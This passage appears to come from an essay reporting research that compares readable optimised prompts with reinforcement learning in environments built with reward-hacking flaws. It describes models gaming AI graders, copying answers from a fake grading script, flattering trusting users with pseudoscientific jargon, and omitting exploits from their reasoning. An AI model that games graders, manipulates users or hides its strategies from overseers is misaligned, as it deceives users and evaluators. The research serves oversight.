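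- In a word game, the model had to build a chain of linked words and then criticise its own work. An AI grader read the criticism, so the model scored better by insisting that every link was sound.

Optimised instructions that caused frequent hacking described the exploit in a significant majority of cases. In all three environments, the models trained by reinforcement learning hacked at similar rates but mentioned the exploit less consistently in their written reasoning. With the simulated users, one optimised prompt described the whole procedure, including how to recognise a trusting user from past conversations and which technical-sounding words to reassure them with. The trained models sometimes admitted in their reasoning that they didn't believe the user's ideas, but very rarely mentioned that they were treating trusting and sceptical users differently.

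The comparison somewhat favours prompts, because Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning. The choice was still sensible, because an overseer most needs help with exploits that leave no trace in the reasoning.

Biddulph and Carroll then had a language model delete the instructions that described the exploit. Hacking generally became less common. The flawed score fell, while performance on the real task improved, so the prompts had also contained useful advice that survived the editing. They also developed a way to shorten prompts by removing instructions that didn't help the score, which made the exploits easier to spot.

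The editing didn't always remove everything. One edited prompt still told the model that it was a logic engine for interacting with a grading script, which made it more likely to copy an answer from a fake script in the question. Another still told the model to use jargon such as "quantum", which tended to make it support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll think that a careful person could catch such remnants, since each training run produces only one prompt. Wahi is more cautious and warns that people can read every word of a prompt and still not foresee what it will make a model do. In one case Wahi reports, a revised prompt raised a system's pass rate with an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the system became no more precise at its job of finding defects.

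Readable training was also less effective in two of the three environments, where no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Part of the gap closed when the researchers showed GEPA sample answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning, even without that model's reasoning. The rest may come partly from strategies that are hard to put into words, as Barnes feared, and partly from a weak search, which Biddulph and Carroll think could be improved a lot. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

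An optimised prompt resembles Z in that a search finds it, people can read it, and its score depends on how well it works in use. But this search maximised reward alone, with no human prior. That is like choosing a husky rule by only the second term of the score, on which the white-pixel rule and the wolf-like-dog rule tie. Human judgement came in only afterwards, when a language model deleted what people would object to. The researchers also knew what to look for, because they had built the exploits themselves. And there was no D′ of questions that people couldn't answer.

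The experiment also differed from Christiano's proposal in who used the text. In the proposal, people or networks that imitate them use Z, so a fact they don't already know can affect their answers only if it is written down. In the experiment, a language model followed the prompt, and it brought its own knowledge and habits. This mattered in an early version of the word game, where the model often left out the criticism of its own work even before any optimisation, so the trick didn't have to be written into the optimised prompt.
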